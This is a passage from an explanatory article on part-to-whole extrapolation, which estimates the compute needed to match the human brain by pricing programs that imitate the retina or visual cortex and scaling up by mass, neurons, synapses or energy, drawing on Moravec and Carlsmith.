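# Estimating the Computing Power Needed to Imitate a Whole Brain from the Cost of Imitating a Small Part

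## What the estimate is and what it assumes

Part-to-whole extrapolation is a method for estimating how much computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. An estimator picks a small piece of the nervous system whose work scientists understand fairly well, finds out how much computing power a program needs to do the same work, and multiplies that by how much larger the whole brain is. The piece is usually the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the retina would take a billion computer instructions per second and that matching the brain would take 100,000 times as many. Forecasters have used such figures to guess when computers would become powerful enough, or cheap enough, for human-level AI.

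The method is appealing because so little is known about the rest of the brain. Researchers can't say what task most circuits perform, so they can't specify programs to replace them. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, and this ignorance was a constant theme. The circuits whose tasks are known are mostly those that receive signals from the senses or send commands to the muscles. An estimator who starts with these can use programs that engineers have already written, but the result then depends on how the estimator scales up from that part to the whole brain.

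### Neurons, spikes and FLOP/s

A neuron is a cell specialised to send and receive signals. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the cell's long output fibre. The fibre's branches end at synapses, which are junctions with other neurons. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synapse event. It can release chemicals into a narrow gap, and these raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight. Weights change with the past activity of the neurons on both sides, and much of learning seems to consist of such changes.

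The usual figure for the human brain, 86 billion neurons, is less certain than it looks. It comes from a 2009 count of four men's brains, and Goriely calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that four brains can only place the average between about 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains gave 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made that later count, defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute hardly matters for estimates of computing power, because it concerns a factor of less than two and the other inputs are uncertain by factors of ten.

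One of those inputs is the number of synapses, which Carlsmith puts at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron on average, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all. As a rough check, a cubic millimetre of human cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) holds about 700 million synapses, and the cortex has a volume of about 475,000 cubic millimetres, so the cortex alone has about 3 × 10^14 synapses.

Both of those cortical figures appear in Lennie (2003), *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, which is also the best source on how often neurons fire. Lennie estimated the firing rate from the cortex's energy use. A single spike in a human cortical neuron uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. From the cortex's measured sugar consumption, Lennie subtracted the energy needed for general upkeep and for holding neurons at their resting voltage, which left only about 13% for spikes.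 Across 19 billion cortical neurons, that is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second. Choosing every uncertain input to minimize the energy per spike raised the estimate only to 0.94. Electrode recordings often show much higher rates, but they tend to pick up the more active neurons. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates this bias at around a factor of ten and gives a range of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1.

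The usual unit of computing power is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation is one simple arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A V100, a graphics chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020, can do about 10^14 of them per second. Older texts count instructions instead, in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). An instruction is not the same as a floating-point operation, but people making estimates this rough tend to compare the two without converting.

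A FLOP/s figure covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough memory and communication to keep its arithmetic units busy, and warns that real machines often do not.

### Imitation, simulation and emulation

"Doing what the brain does" can mean imitation, simulation or emulation, which need different amounts of computing power. An imitation is any program that produces the same outputs as a brain, or part of one, from the same inputs, by any method. A simulation runs a model of neurons and synapses, whether or not it behaves like a real brain. An emulation is a simulation faithful enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour through the same internal dynamics. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for anything that matches a system's outputs, which is imitation under these definitions.

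A simulation of an animal can fall far short of emulating it, as with the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the worm's 302 neurons since 1986. Simulations of the worm now reproduce some basic behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In 2020 Carlsmith could find none that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations, and did not think a lack of computing power was the main obstacle.

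Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to imitate the brain works out at about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the combined job of a thousand neurons at a time without modelling any of them.

### The formula and its premise

Written out, the extrapolation is one line:

cost of whole = cost of part × (size of whole ÷ size of part)

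"Size" can mean mass, volume, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use. Depending on which measure is used (the scaling basis), the brain-to-retina ratio ranges from about 1,000 to 1,000,000.

To see what the formula takes for granted, imagine cutting the brain into 100,000 retina-sized pieces, pricing each as though it sat alone on a bench, and adding up the bills. The total is right only if a unit of tissue costs the same to imitate alone as when it is joined to everything else. (It also has to be true that the average piece is about as hard to imitate as the retina. That is a worry about differences between tissues, and it would remain even if joining pieces together cost nothing.)

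The premise could make the estimate too low or too high. The retina mostly sends signals out and receives few back, so a program imitating it can take in an image, produce its output and stop. A patch of cortex exchanges signals with other patches whose activity depends in turn on its own, and handling that exchange may take computing that an isolated piece doesn't require. The estimate could be too high because some computing can be shared between pieces. Carlsmith describes a neural network that predicts the firing of cells in a salamander's retina. It needs about 20 billion FLOP/s to predict one cell and, by his estimate, would need only about 22 billion for 2,500 cells, because nearly all the computing goes into a first stage used for every cell. This holds only while the cells respond to the same small image, since a larger image would enlarge the first stage.

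A more general formula leaves the matter open:

cost ∝ size^β

The scaling exponent β is 1 when cost grows in proportion to size, more than 1 when it grows faster and less than 1 when it grows more slowly. If the whole is R times the size of the part, the multiplier becomes R^β, so the simple formula is off by a factor of R^(β − 1). With R at 100,000, small changes in β go a long way:

| Exponent β | Multiplier from part to whole | Compared with proportional growth |
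|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 32,000 | about 3 times less |
| 1 | 100,000 | the same |
| 1.1 | about 316,000 | about 3 times more |
| 1.23 | about 1.4 million | about 14 times more |
| 1.5 | about 32 million | about 316 times more |
| 2 | 10 billion | 100,000 times more |

When R is 100,000, each increase of 0.1 in β multiplies the estimate by about 3.2. Starting from a larger piece of the brain lowers R, which makes the estimate less sensitive to β. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the estimate by about 32 when R is 1,000, compared with about 316 when R is 100,000.

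These exponents are illustrative, not measurements of how the required computing power grows with brain size. An estimate for the retina alone cannot determine β, because β is the slope of the curve and a single part gives only one point on it. Finding the slope would take an estimate for a second piece of a very different size, or for the whole brain, and even then a difference between tissues could be mistaken for an effect of size.

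Some exponents are more plausible than others. An exponent of 2 would fit a brain in which every neuron interacted with every other, but even 10^15 synapses among 86 billion neurons could link at most about one in seven million of the possible pairs, counting each direction separately. Exponents also appear in anatomy, but they describe other quantities. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024), for instance, uses a rule in which the share of neurons with long-range connections is proportional to the total number of neurons to the power −0.16, so the share falls as the total rises. This rule describes wiring, and the number of operations per second needed to simulate that wiring depends on the program and the machine.

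### Counting synapse events instead

The main alternative counts synapse events across the whole brain and estimates the computation each one requires, instead of scaling up from a small part. Carlsmith gives this approach more weight than any other. Between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, produce 10^13 to 10^15 synapse events per second.

The low estimate is 1 FLOP per event, because the spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage in a single addition. The high estimate is 100 FLOP per event, which includes a published figure of 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, plus an allowance for other complications. Multiplying these by the low and high estimates of events per second gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

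Each neuron also combines its inputs and either fires or stays silent. The simplest model of this, a threshold unit as in artificial neural networks, needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the compute needed for learning probably falls in the same range, and guesses that the brain's other kinds of signalling, such as slow-spreading chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, would not add much.

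The estimate depends heavily on counting computation only for spikes that arrive. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (2025) points out that a neuron that fires about once a second is silent in 99.9% of milliseconds. A program that still updated every synapse every millisecond would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Single neurons may also be harder to imitate than the simple models suggest. In one 2020 study, researchers needed a network that used about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to reproduce a detailed model of one cortical neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

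Counting parts can also give too high an estimate. Someone who applied the method to a V100 chip without knowing how it works might count one operation per transistor per clock tick and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, and concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. The method estimates how much computing power would be enough, which leaves open whether a better design could use less.

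The two methods have different weaknesses. The synapse count uses totals for the whole brain, so it already includes the synapses between distant regions and needs no size ratio. But it still omits the resources needed to carry messages around a computer, and someone has to judge which biological details matter without a working program to check that judgement against. Part-to-whole extrapolation starts with a program that does at least some of the part's job, but then has to scale up from the part to the whole. Carlsmith trusts retina-based estimates less, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and because nobody is sure how much computing power a full replacement for it would need. Moravec's total, about 10^14 instructions per second, falls inside the range from the synapse count, but this is mild support at best because the range spans a factor of 10,000.

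### The steps

An estimator who wants a number from part-to-whole extrapolation, and some idea of how far to trust it, has roughly these jobs to do:

1. Choose a separate region, meaning a piece of nervous tissue with few, identifiable inputs and outputs and little feedback from the rest of the brain, and price a program that does its work.
2. Choose a scaling basis and work out how many times larger the brain is.
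3. Ask what the region's isolation hides, above all long-range connections and recurrence (connections that feed a circuit's output back into it), and correct for them.
4. Add the cost of storing data and moving it around, which FLOP/s leave out.
5. Take off whatever makes the whole cheaper per unit than the part, such as groups of neurons that duplicate one another's work.
6. Compare the result with simulations that people have run at or near the scale of a human brain.
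7. Set the result against the price and growth of computing to get a date.
8. Decide what kind of AI the date is for, since an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal traffic and another sort of imitation may find a way around it.

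## Choosing a brain region and pricing its imitation

To estimate the computing power needed to do the work of part of the brain, an estimator has to know that part's inputs and outputs. These are easiest to identify at the edges of the nervous system, for reasons that the neuroscientist Markus Meister gave in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). Someone studying a sense organ fully controls the stimulus, and someone studying the nerves that drive a muscle can measure accurately what the muscle does. Both also know that they are measuring the right thing, whereas someone who records spikes in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that helps form memories, can't tell which features of those spikes matter and which are accidents of biology.

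The retina is the best case. Light falls on about 100 million light-sensitive cells, two further layers of cells process their signals, and about a million ganglion cells send the results along the optic nerve as spikes. All visual input to the brain comes this way, so the retina's function is easy to state. The brain sends few signals back, so experimenters can learn a lot by removing a retina from an animal, projecting a film onto it and recording the spikes it produces.

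Meister doubts that anyone will manage the same for the middle of the brain. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to assign an understandable job to each small chunk of tissue, but he expects little success because the chunks are massively interconnected, and a signal injected into one part of the brain turns up in many others. Carlsmith collected examples from V1, the first area of the cortex to handle signals from the eyes. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements, and their response to the same scene depends on where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. In recordings from 307 V1 neurons in monkeys, the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons.

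An estimator could also start from separate regions other than the retina. Fairly simple models capture the main behaviour of the roughly 30 neurons in a crab's stomach that produce the rhythms of its stomach muscles, and of a locust neuron that helps the insect jump away from approaching objects. But going from 30 neurons to a human brain means multiplying by about three billion, compared with a million at most for the retina, so any error in the scaling exponent would have a larger effect on the estimate.

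### Whether the understood parts are the easy parts

Scientists may understand these regions because the regions are simple. If so, the computing power needed to imitate the retina is a poor guide to what the rest of the brain would need, and every success with a simple model is biased evidence. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, raised this possibility with Carlsmith. The success of simple models for circuits A, B and C is little evidence about circuits X, Y and Z if X, Y and Z remain unmodelled because simple models fail there.

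Carlsmith replies that researchers may have done better at the edges of the nervous system because they can identify, measure and manipulate the inputs and outputs there. This doesn't necessarily mean that neurons deeper in take more computing power to imitate.

One way to test the reply is to look at deeper brain regions that experimenters could access. In a 2007 study on Carlsmith's list, researchers recorded the spikes entering and leaving one part of the hippocampus while rats did a memory task. They reported that their model predicted the output from the input with about 95% accuracy. That result favours Carlsmith, but the results for V1 are less encouraging. Neuroscientists often score a model by the share of "explainable variance" it captures, meaning the variation in a cell's firing that recurs when the animal sees the same thing again. Good models of the retina capture about 80%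 of it, while a leading 2019 model of monkey V1 captured about 52%. Since this measure already excludes variation that doesn't repeat, the experimenters' lack of control over V1's other inputs probably can't explain the whole shortfall. V1 may do something harder with the image, or the researchers may have had too little data. Access is a good explanation of why scientists started with the retina, but it doesn't establish that other regions take the same computing power to imitate.

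### Moravec's price for the retina

Moravec reached his figure of a billion instructions per second by multiplying three numbers:

10^6 output cells × 100 calculations × 10 times per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The output cells are the ganglion cells. Moravec treated each one as signalling either an edge (a difference in brightness between neighbouring places) or a motion (a difference between one moment and the next) in its own patch of the image. The figure of 100 calculations comes from his experience with robot vision, where programs took about that many instructions to detect one edge or motion in comparable video. Ten per second is roughly the rate at which people can no longer tell separate images apart. He acknowledged in an earlier book that people can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, and using that rate would make the estimate five times higher.

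The figure of 100 instructions is probably about right for detecting edges and motion. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, expected Moravec's robot-vision estimates to be accurate. But retinas do more than this. Their circuits also anticipate where a moving object is going, signal when an expected flash fails to arrive, adjust to the light level and suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Moravec's program would also output edges and motions instead of spikes, so it would do a similar job to the retina without strictly imitating it.

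### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

Since then, researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict how real ganglion cells respond. These networks consist of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds the results. Training changes the weights until the network's output matches the recordings. Carlsmith based his own estimates of the computing power needed to imitate the retina on two of these networks. He chose ones that researchers had tested on natural images, because responses to natural images are harder to predict than responses to the spots and moving bars common in laboratories.

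Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' real responses, where 1 would be a perfect match. The cells' own responses to repeats of the same images had a correlation of only about 0.8 with each other, so the network was fairly close to the best possible score.

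Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate retinas with a two-layer recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. The network captured about 80% of the explainable variance.

Experts disagree somewhat about how near such models are to a full imitation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), Baccus, a co-author of the salamander work, said that a model should predict each cell's responses as well as the cell's own responses to repeats of the same stimulus do, and should also reproduce the correlations between cells. He thought larger networks of the same type would probably meet this standard. At the time, his laboratory had not checked the correlations between cells and had done little testing in dim light or with sudden changes between dim and bright. He also pointed out that an average score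 can hide an important mistake, since a model that misses a tiger in the bushes might lose very little correlation.

E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina, was more cautious in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020). He said that researchers were "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code. Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell, which do very different things, and retinas vary between species and between individuals. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from roughly 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even that might be too little, because nobody can show a retina every possible image. He still believed that an adequate model was possible. (The poor performance of retinal implants is a separate matter. Meister blames the difficulty of connecting electrodes to the right nerve fibres, and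 thinks the computing is within reach.)

Covering the missing conditions would presumably require some additional computation. Meister expects adaptation to changing light to add little, since a three-variable model of it is already about 80% accurate.

### How the price depends on sharing

Baccus gave enough detail about the salamander network to work out by hand why imitating 2,500 cells takes little more computation than imitating one. The input is an image of 50 × 50 pixels at 40 successive moments, 10 milliseconds apart. Each unit in the first layer receives a patch of 15 × 15 pixels over all 40 moments, or 9,000 values. Each value needs one multiplication and one addition, and cutting off negative results takes one more operation, for a total of 18,001 per unit. The layer has 8 sets of 36 × 36 units, so it needs about 187 million operations. The second layer has fewer units with smaller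 filters and needs about 10.5 million. The final layer combines 8 × 26 × 26 values into a prediction for one ganglion cell, which takes only 10,816 operations.

The total is about 197 million operations for each 10-millisecond step, or 19.7 billion FLOP/s. The first layer accounts for about 95% of it. To predict a second ganglion cell that responds to the same image, the network needs only another 10,816 operations per step, which comes to about 1.1 million FLOP/s:

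cost ≈ 19.7 billion + 1.1 million × number of cells (in FLOP/s)

The price per cell therefore depends almost entirely on how many cells share the first two layers.

| Cells modelled together | Total FLOP/s | FLOP/s per cell | Price of a million cells at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 billion | 20 billion | 2 × 10^16 |
| 10 | 19.7 billion | 2 billion | 2 × 10^15 |
| 676 | 20.4 billion | 30 million | 3 × 10^13 |
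| 2,500 | 22.4 billion | 9 million | 9 × 10^12 |

A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, so the second row is closest to what the researchers did. Carlsmith used the last row, which he rounded to 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole retina. He admitted that he had no clear way to choose the number of cells.

His choice amounts to one ganglion cell per pixel, and it holds up reasonably well if the network grows to cover a whole retina. Applying the same filters across a million-pixel image would take about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s in the first two layers, and predicting a million cells would add about 10^12. The estimate depends more on how many pixels the image has. The retina has about 5 million cones, the cells that handle bright light, and one pixel per cone would raise the total to about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. One pixel for each of the 100 million light-sensitive cells would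 raise it to about 1.6 × 10^15. Finer pixels would also need wider filters to cover the same area, which would require still more computation.

For the primate network, Carlsmith counted about 53,000 multiply-and-add steps, or roughly 10^5 FLOP, for every 0.83 milliseconds, which is about 10^8 FLOP/s. He wasn't sure how the required compute would grow with the number of cells, so he assumed that each cell needed the full amount and got 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

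The primate network's per-cell figure is ten times higher because Carlsmith divided the salamander network's computation among 2,500 cells but didn't divide the primate network's, even though it also shares its layers between cells. If each network's full computation were assigned to a single cell, the salamander network would need more than 100 times as much as the primate network.

### Why the networks cost so much more than Moravec's program

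Estimates of 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s are four to five orders of magnitude above Moravec's 10^9. Splitting each estimate into the computation per update and the number of updates per second makes the gap easier to understand.

| | Calculations per output cell per update | Updates per second | Calculations per output cell per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
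| Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2,500 cells | 90,000 | 100 | 9 million |
| Batty and colleagues, one cell | 106,000 | 1,200 | 130 million |

Some of the difference comes from timing. A robot can find edges ten times a second, but a program that imitates neurons has to predict the timing of their spikes to within 10 milliseconds in one case and less than 1 millisecond in the other. This accounts for a factor of 10 in the first case and 120 in the second.

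The remaining factor of about 1,000 comes from the work done at each update. A hundred instructions are enough to multiply and add up about 50 pixel values, whereas one first-layer unit of the salamander network handles 9,000. The retina's other functions must explain some of this difference, but Carlsmith would be surprised if they explained all of it. He suspects that the networks use more computing power than the task requires, possibly much more. Researchers chose the image size and the number of units for convenience and accuracy, and had little reason to minimize computing power. The networks could probably be made more efficient. For instance, if a filter can be split into a spatial pattern and a time course, it needs only 225 + 40 = 265 multiplications instead of 9,000. Baccus also expected that building in some of the retina's own non-linear mechanisms would allow simpler networks.

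Some evidence supports Carlsmith's suspicion. In a 2016 talk, Meister described a much simpler model, a single filter followed by a non-linear step. Its predictions for a natural film had a correlation of about 0.8 with the real response, compared with 0.85 to 0.9 between real responses to repeats of the film. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 takes in about 60 times as many values per image as the salamander network and identifies the object in the picture, yet running it ten times a second takes about 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier processes a tenth as many images per second and doesn't have to predict spikes, though it presumably has to find edges in order to identify the object.

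Sarpeshkar (2010), whom Carlsmith cites, gives an estimate for the retina that falls between the extremes. He assumed that each of the retina's roughly one billion synapses requires one multiplication 12 times a second, which gives about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found little justification for this assumption.

To estimate the computing power needed to reproduce the retina's actual output, an estimator should start from the networks, since nobody has shown that a program using as little computing power as Moravec's can do it. A much lower figure may be enough if the goal is only a machine that sees as well as a person.

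Newer research supports the use of networks with several layers. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, describes deep networks as the most successful class of retina model so far, though it is hard to tell how they produce their results. Two layers often suffice for still pictures flashed on a screen, but moving natural scenes seem to need at least three, the number Maheswaranathan and colleagues used. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) got better predictions by changing the filters. An ordinary filter adds up weighted pixel values, and a higher-order one also uses products of them. This is in the spirit of Baccus's suggestion, though a gain in accuracy doesn't by itself reduce the computing power the program needs.

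### Image classifiers as stand-ins for the visual cortex

The visual cortex has one advantage over the retina as a starting point, which is that it is part of the cortex and makes up a larger share of the brain. An image classifier is the obvious program to use for the estimate. Networks trained only to name objects resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Units in their early layers detect edges at particular angles, as V1 neurons do. In the 2019 study of monkey V1, a model built on a classifier's internal activity captured 51.6% of the explainable variance, slightly more than the 49.8% captured by a network trained directly on the neural recordings.

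Carlsmith's estimate starts from EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. Its top five guesses include the right label about 95% of the time, which is roughly as good as a person. People can recognize about ten images a second, so the starting estimate is 10^10 FLOP/s. He then needs two unknown numbers: the share of the visual cortex's capacity used for this kind of recognition, and how much more computing power the classifier would need to match people fully.

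| | Share of visual cortex doing this work | Extra computing needed | Implied price of the visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 10^14 FLOP/s |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s |

Carlsmith calls these inputs made up. The factor of 10 adjusts for the optic nerve having a million fibres, while the classifier takes about 150,000 input values. The factor of 100 covers the extra computation for a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. He offers no evidence for the last factor of 10. Scaling the table's figures up by neuron count gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a whole brain, which he takes as weak evidence that his estimate from synapses isn't much too low.

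The share is the worse of the two unknowns, because it may not have a true value. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that even a cautious answer, such as "at least a millionth", means anything. The visual cortex also fills in gaps in a moving image, keeps learning, and helps people find their way around a three-dimensional world, none of which a classifier with fixed weights does. Estimates based on other tasks have the same problem. Carlsmith lists some that start from speech recognition at 10^9 FLOP/s, assuming it takes up more than 0.1% of the brain, and from translation at 10^11 FLOP/s, assuming about 1%.

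Matching human performance is also hard to define. Changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier call a school bus an ostrich. In 2019, classifiers' performance dropped by 40 to 45 percentage points on a new set of photographs of everyday objects, although a larger network recovered much of the loss the next year. The standard test uses 1,000 categories, while people can probably recognize more than 10,000.

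The estimate also depends on which program is chosen. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a short online post, bases its estimate for V1 on a much larger classifier, CoAtNet-7, which needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image. At ten images a second, that makes 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s for V1's 280 million neurons. EfficientNet-B2 does the same kind of task with about 1/2,600 of the computing power, so two estimates could differ by a factor of 2,600 from the choice of program alone. Classification is also not an especially demanding task. EfficientDet-D7, which also has to find where each object is, needs about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2.

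The post makes its calculation first and then lists what it left out. The eye has about 120 million rods, the cells that work in dim light, while the classifier takes in about a quarter of a million pixels. The visual system also has to piece together a scene from blurred glimpses as the eye moves, and follow how the scene changes. The post concludes that it was wrong to assume that an existing program covers what this region does. That seems right, and it makes the visual cortex a less certain starting point than the retina, even though the cortex is closer to the rest of the brain. With the retina, an estimator can compare the program's output with the real output, cell by cell.

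### Predicting the visual cortex directly

Researchers can now make the same comparison in the visual cortex, at least in mice. The MICrONS project recorded neurons' activity in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. *BioNIC* (2026), which draws on that map to design an image classifier, describes the mapped piece as about a cubic millimetre, with around 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. According to *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), the recordings cover about 75,000 neurons in four visual areas and were made while the mouse watched film clips, computer-generated scenes and moving patterns.

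Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice, and it also predicted the types and connections of cells in the MICrONS data. *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) describes it as the state of the art and credits it with predicting responses to kinds of image outside its training data. This matters for the compute estimate because one of the main doubts about the retina networks is that they were tested on a narrow range of images. The network has an encoder that processes the video, then a recurrent part, then a readout that predicts the responses of individual neurons. A network can imitate the retina to a good approximation without the recurrent part.

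In the largest study, *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. They trained networks of five sizes, from about 1 million to 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) in the main layers. On a public test of predicting responses to video, the 80-million-parameter network reached a correlation of 0.33 with the neurons' activity, up from 0.29 for the previous winner. These scores aren't comparable with the retina's 0.7, because Willeke and colleagues scored each prediction against a single noisy response and didn't correct for the part of the response that changes each time the same video is shown.

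The results also show how much a cortical neuron's activity depends on things other than the image. The 80-million version scored 0.34 when given the video and the previous second of neural activity, and 0.37 when given the video and the simultaneous activity of 256 other neurons. An imitation of this tissue would need to receive such signals from the rest of the brain or from a program that generates them.

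Accuracy improved as the models grew to 80 million parameters but hardly improved beyond that, while more data kept helping. Willeke and colleagues conclude that a shortage of recordings, not of computing power, limits the models' accuracy.

The network's design gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to run it. The network handles its input as 4,096 tokens, or chunks, and uses each parameter in the main layers for about one multiplication and one addition per token. With 88 million such parameters, predicting one second of activity in 3,072 neurons takes about 7 × 10^11 FLOP, or 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron. This is close to the 10^8 per ganglion cell that Carlsmith got from the primate retina network, though the agreement may be a coincidence, since both figures depend on how many cells the computation is divided among. The estimate also leaves out the part of the network that first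 processes the video.

The smallest version's main layers need only about 1/50 as much computing power, and it scored 0.31 instead of 0.34 when given video and past activity. The computing power needed to imitate a cortical neuron therefore depends heavily on the accuracy required, as it does for a ganglion cell. Larger networks gained more from each increase in data, so the best network size and the computing power per neuron will probably rise as laboratories record more data.

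## Choosing what to multiply by

To scale an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain, we must decide how many times more computation the brain does than the retina. Carlsmith gives a multiplier for each of the five scaling bases.

| Scaling basis | Retina | Brain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.02 to 0.4 g | 1,500 g | 4,000 to 100,000 |
| Volume | 0.015 to 0.4 cm³ | 1,500 cm³ | 4,000 to 100,000 |
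| Neurons | 10^7 to 10^8 | 10^11 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Synapses | 10^9 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Energy use | about 5 milliwatts | 20 watts | 4,000 |

The neuron ratio depends on whether it includes the retina's light-sensitive cells. The retina has about 100 million neurons with these cells and tens of millions without them. It makes more sense to leave them out, because all the programs whose computing needs have been estimated so far start from pixel values, so a camera has already done most of what these cells do. If the rest of the retina has 20 million neurons and the brain has 86 billion, the multiplier is about 4,000.

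The synapse ratio is less reliable than it looks, because its lower figure, a billion synapses in the retina, comes from Sarpeshkar, and Carlsmith wasn't sure where Sarpeshkar got it.

### How much a retina weighs

Scaling by mass or by volume gives about the same multiplier, because the brain and retina are both mostly water and weigh about a gram per cubic centimetre. The multipliers range widely because estimates of the retina's weight differ. Moravec puts the weight at 0.02 g, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier, and he rounds this up to 100,000. Sarpeshkar multiplies an area of 2,500 mm² by a thickness of 0.16 mm to get 0.4 g, which makes the brain only 3,750 times heavier.

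Neither figure matches the size of the eye well. An eyeball is about 24 mm across and has a surface of about 1,800 mm², so Sarpeshkar's retina would not fit inside it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes a retina less than a centimetre square, which would cover about a twentieth of that surface. A real retina lines roughly the back two-thirds of it. At Sarpeshkar's thickness, a real retina would weigh about 0.2 g, and the multiplier would be around 8,000.

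Moravec's essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* estimates 50,000 MIPS for a gram of rat brain, the figure implied by 1,000 MIPS for a 0.02 g retina, and calls this step "a risky extrapolation". For a 0.2 g retina, the same reasoning gives 5,000 MIPS per gram.

Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's energy use from its weight, so the energy ratio is not an independent check on the mass ratio. He multiplied 0.2 g of rods by a consumption of 13 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute and got 2.1 milliwatts for the rods in the dark. If the retina weighs half as much as he thought, it also uses half the energy, and the multiplier doubles to about 8,000.

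### From 10^12 to 10^20

Carlsmith applied every multiplier to Moravec's estimate for the retina and to his own two estimates from neural networks.

| Scaling basis | Moravec's program (10^9 calculations per second) | Salamander network (10^13 FLOP/s) | Primate network (10^14 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
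| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

The lowest and highest totals differ by a factor of 100 million. The multiplier accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the estimate of the computing power needed to imitate the retina accounts for a factor of 100,000. Even if the multiplier were known exactly, the total would still be uncertain by a factor of 100,000.

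That comparison understates the multiplier's importance. Someone who wants the retina's actual spikes can ignore the first column, and the two networks differ by only a factor of ten, so the choice of multiplier matters more than the choice of network. Carlsmith takes the network columns as weak evidence that the brain needs more than the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s he got from counting synapse events, but how far they exceed that range depends mostly on the multiplier. Scaling the salamander network by neurons gives 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which is within the range.

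Better anatomical data would only partly narrow the range of multipliers. With a 0.2 g retina and the light-sensitive cells left out, scaling by mass, energy or neuron count gives a multiplier between 4,000 and 10,000. Scaling by synapse count still gives 100,000 or more, because the brain has far more synapses per neuron than the retina does. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about whether to scale by synapses.

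### Moravec and Sandberg

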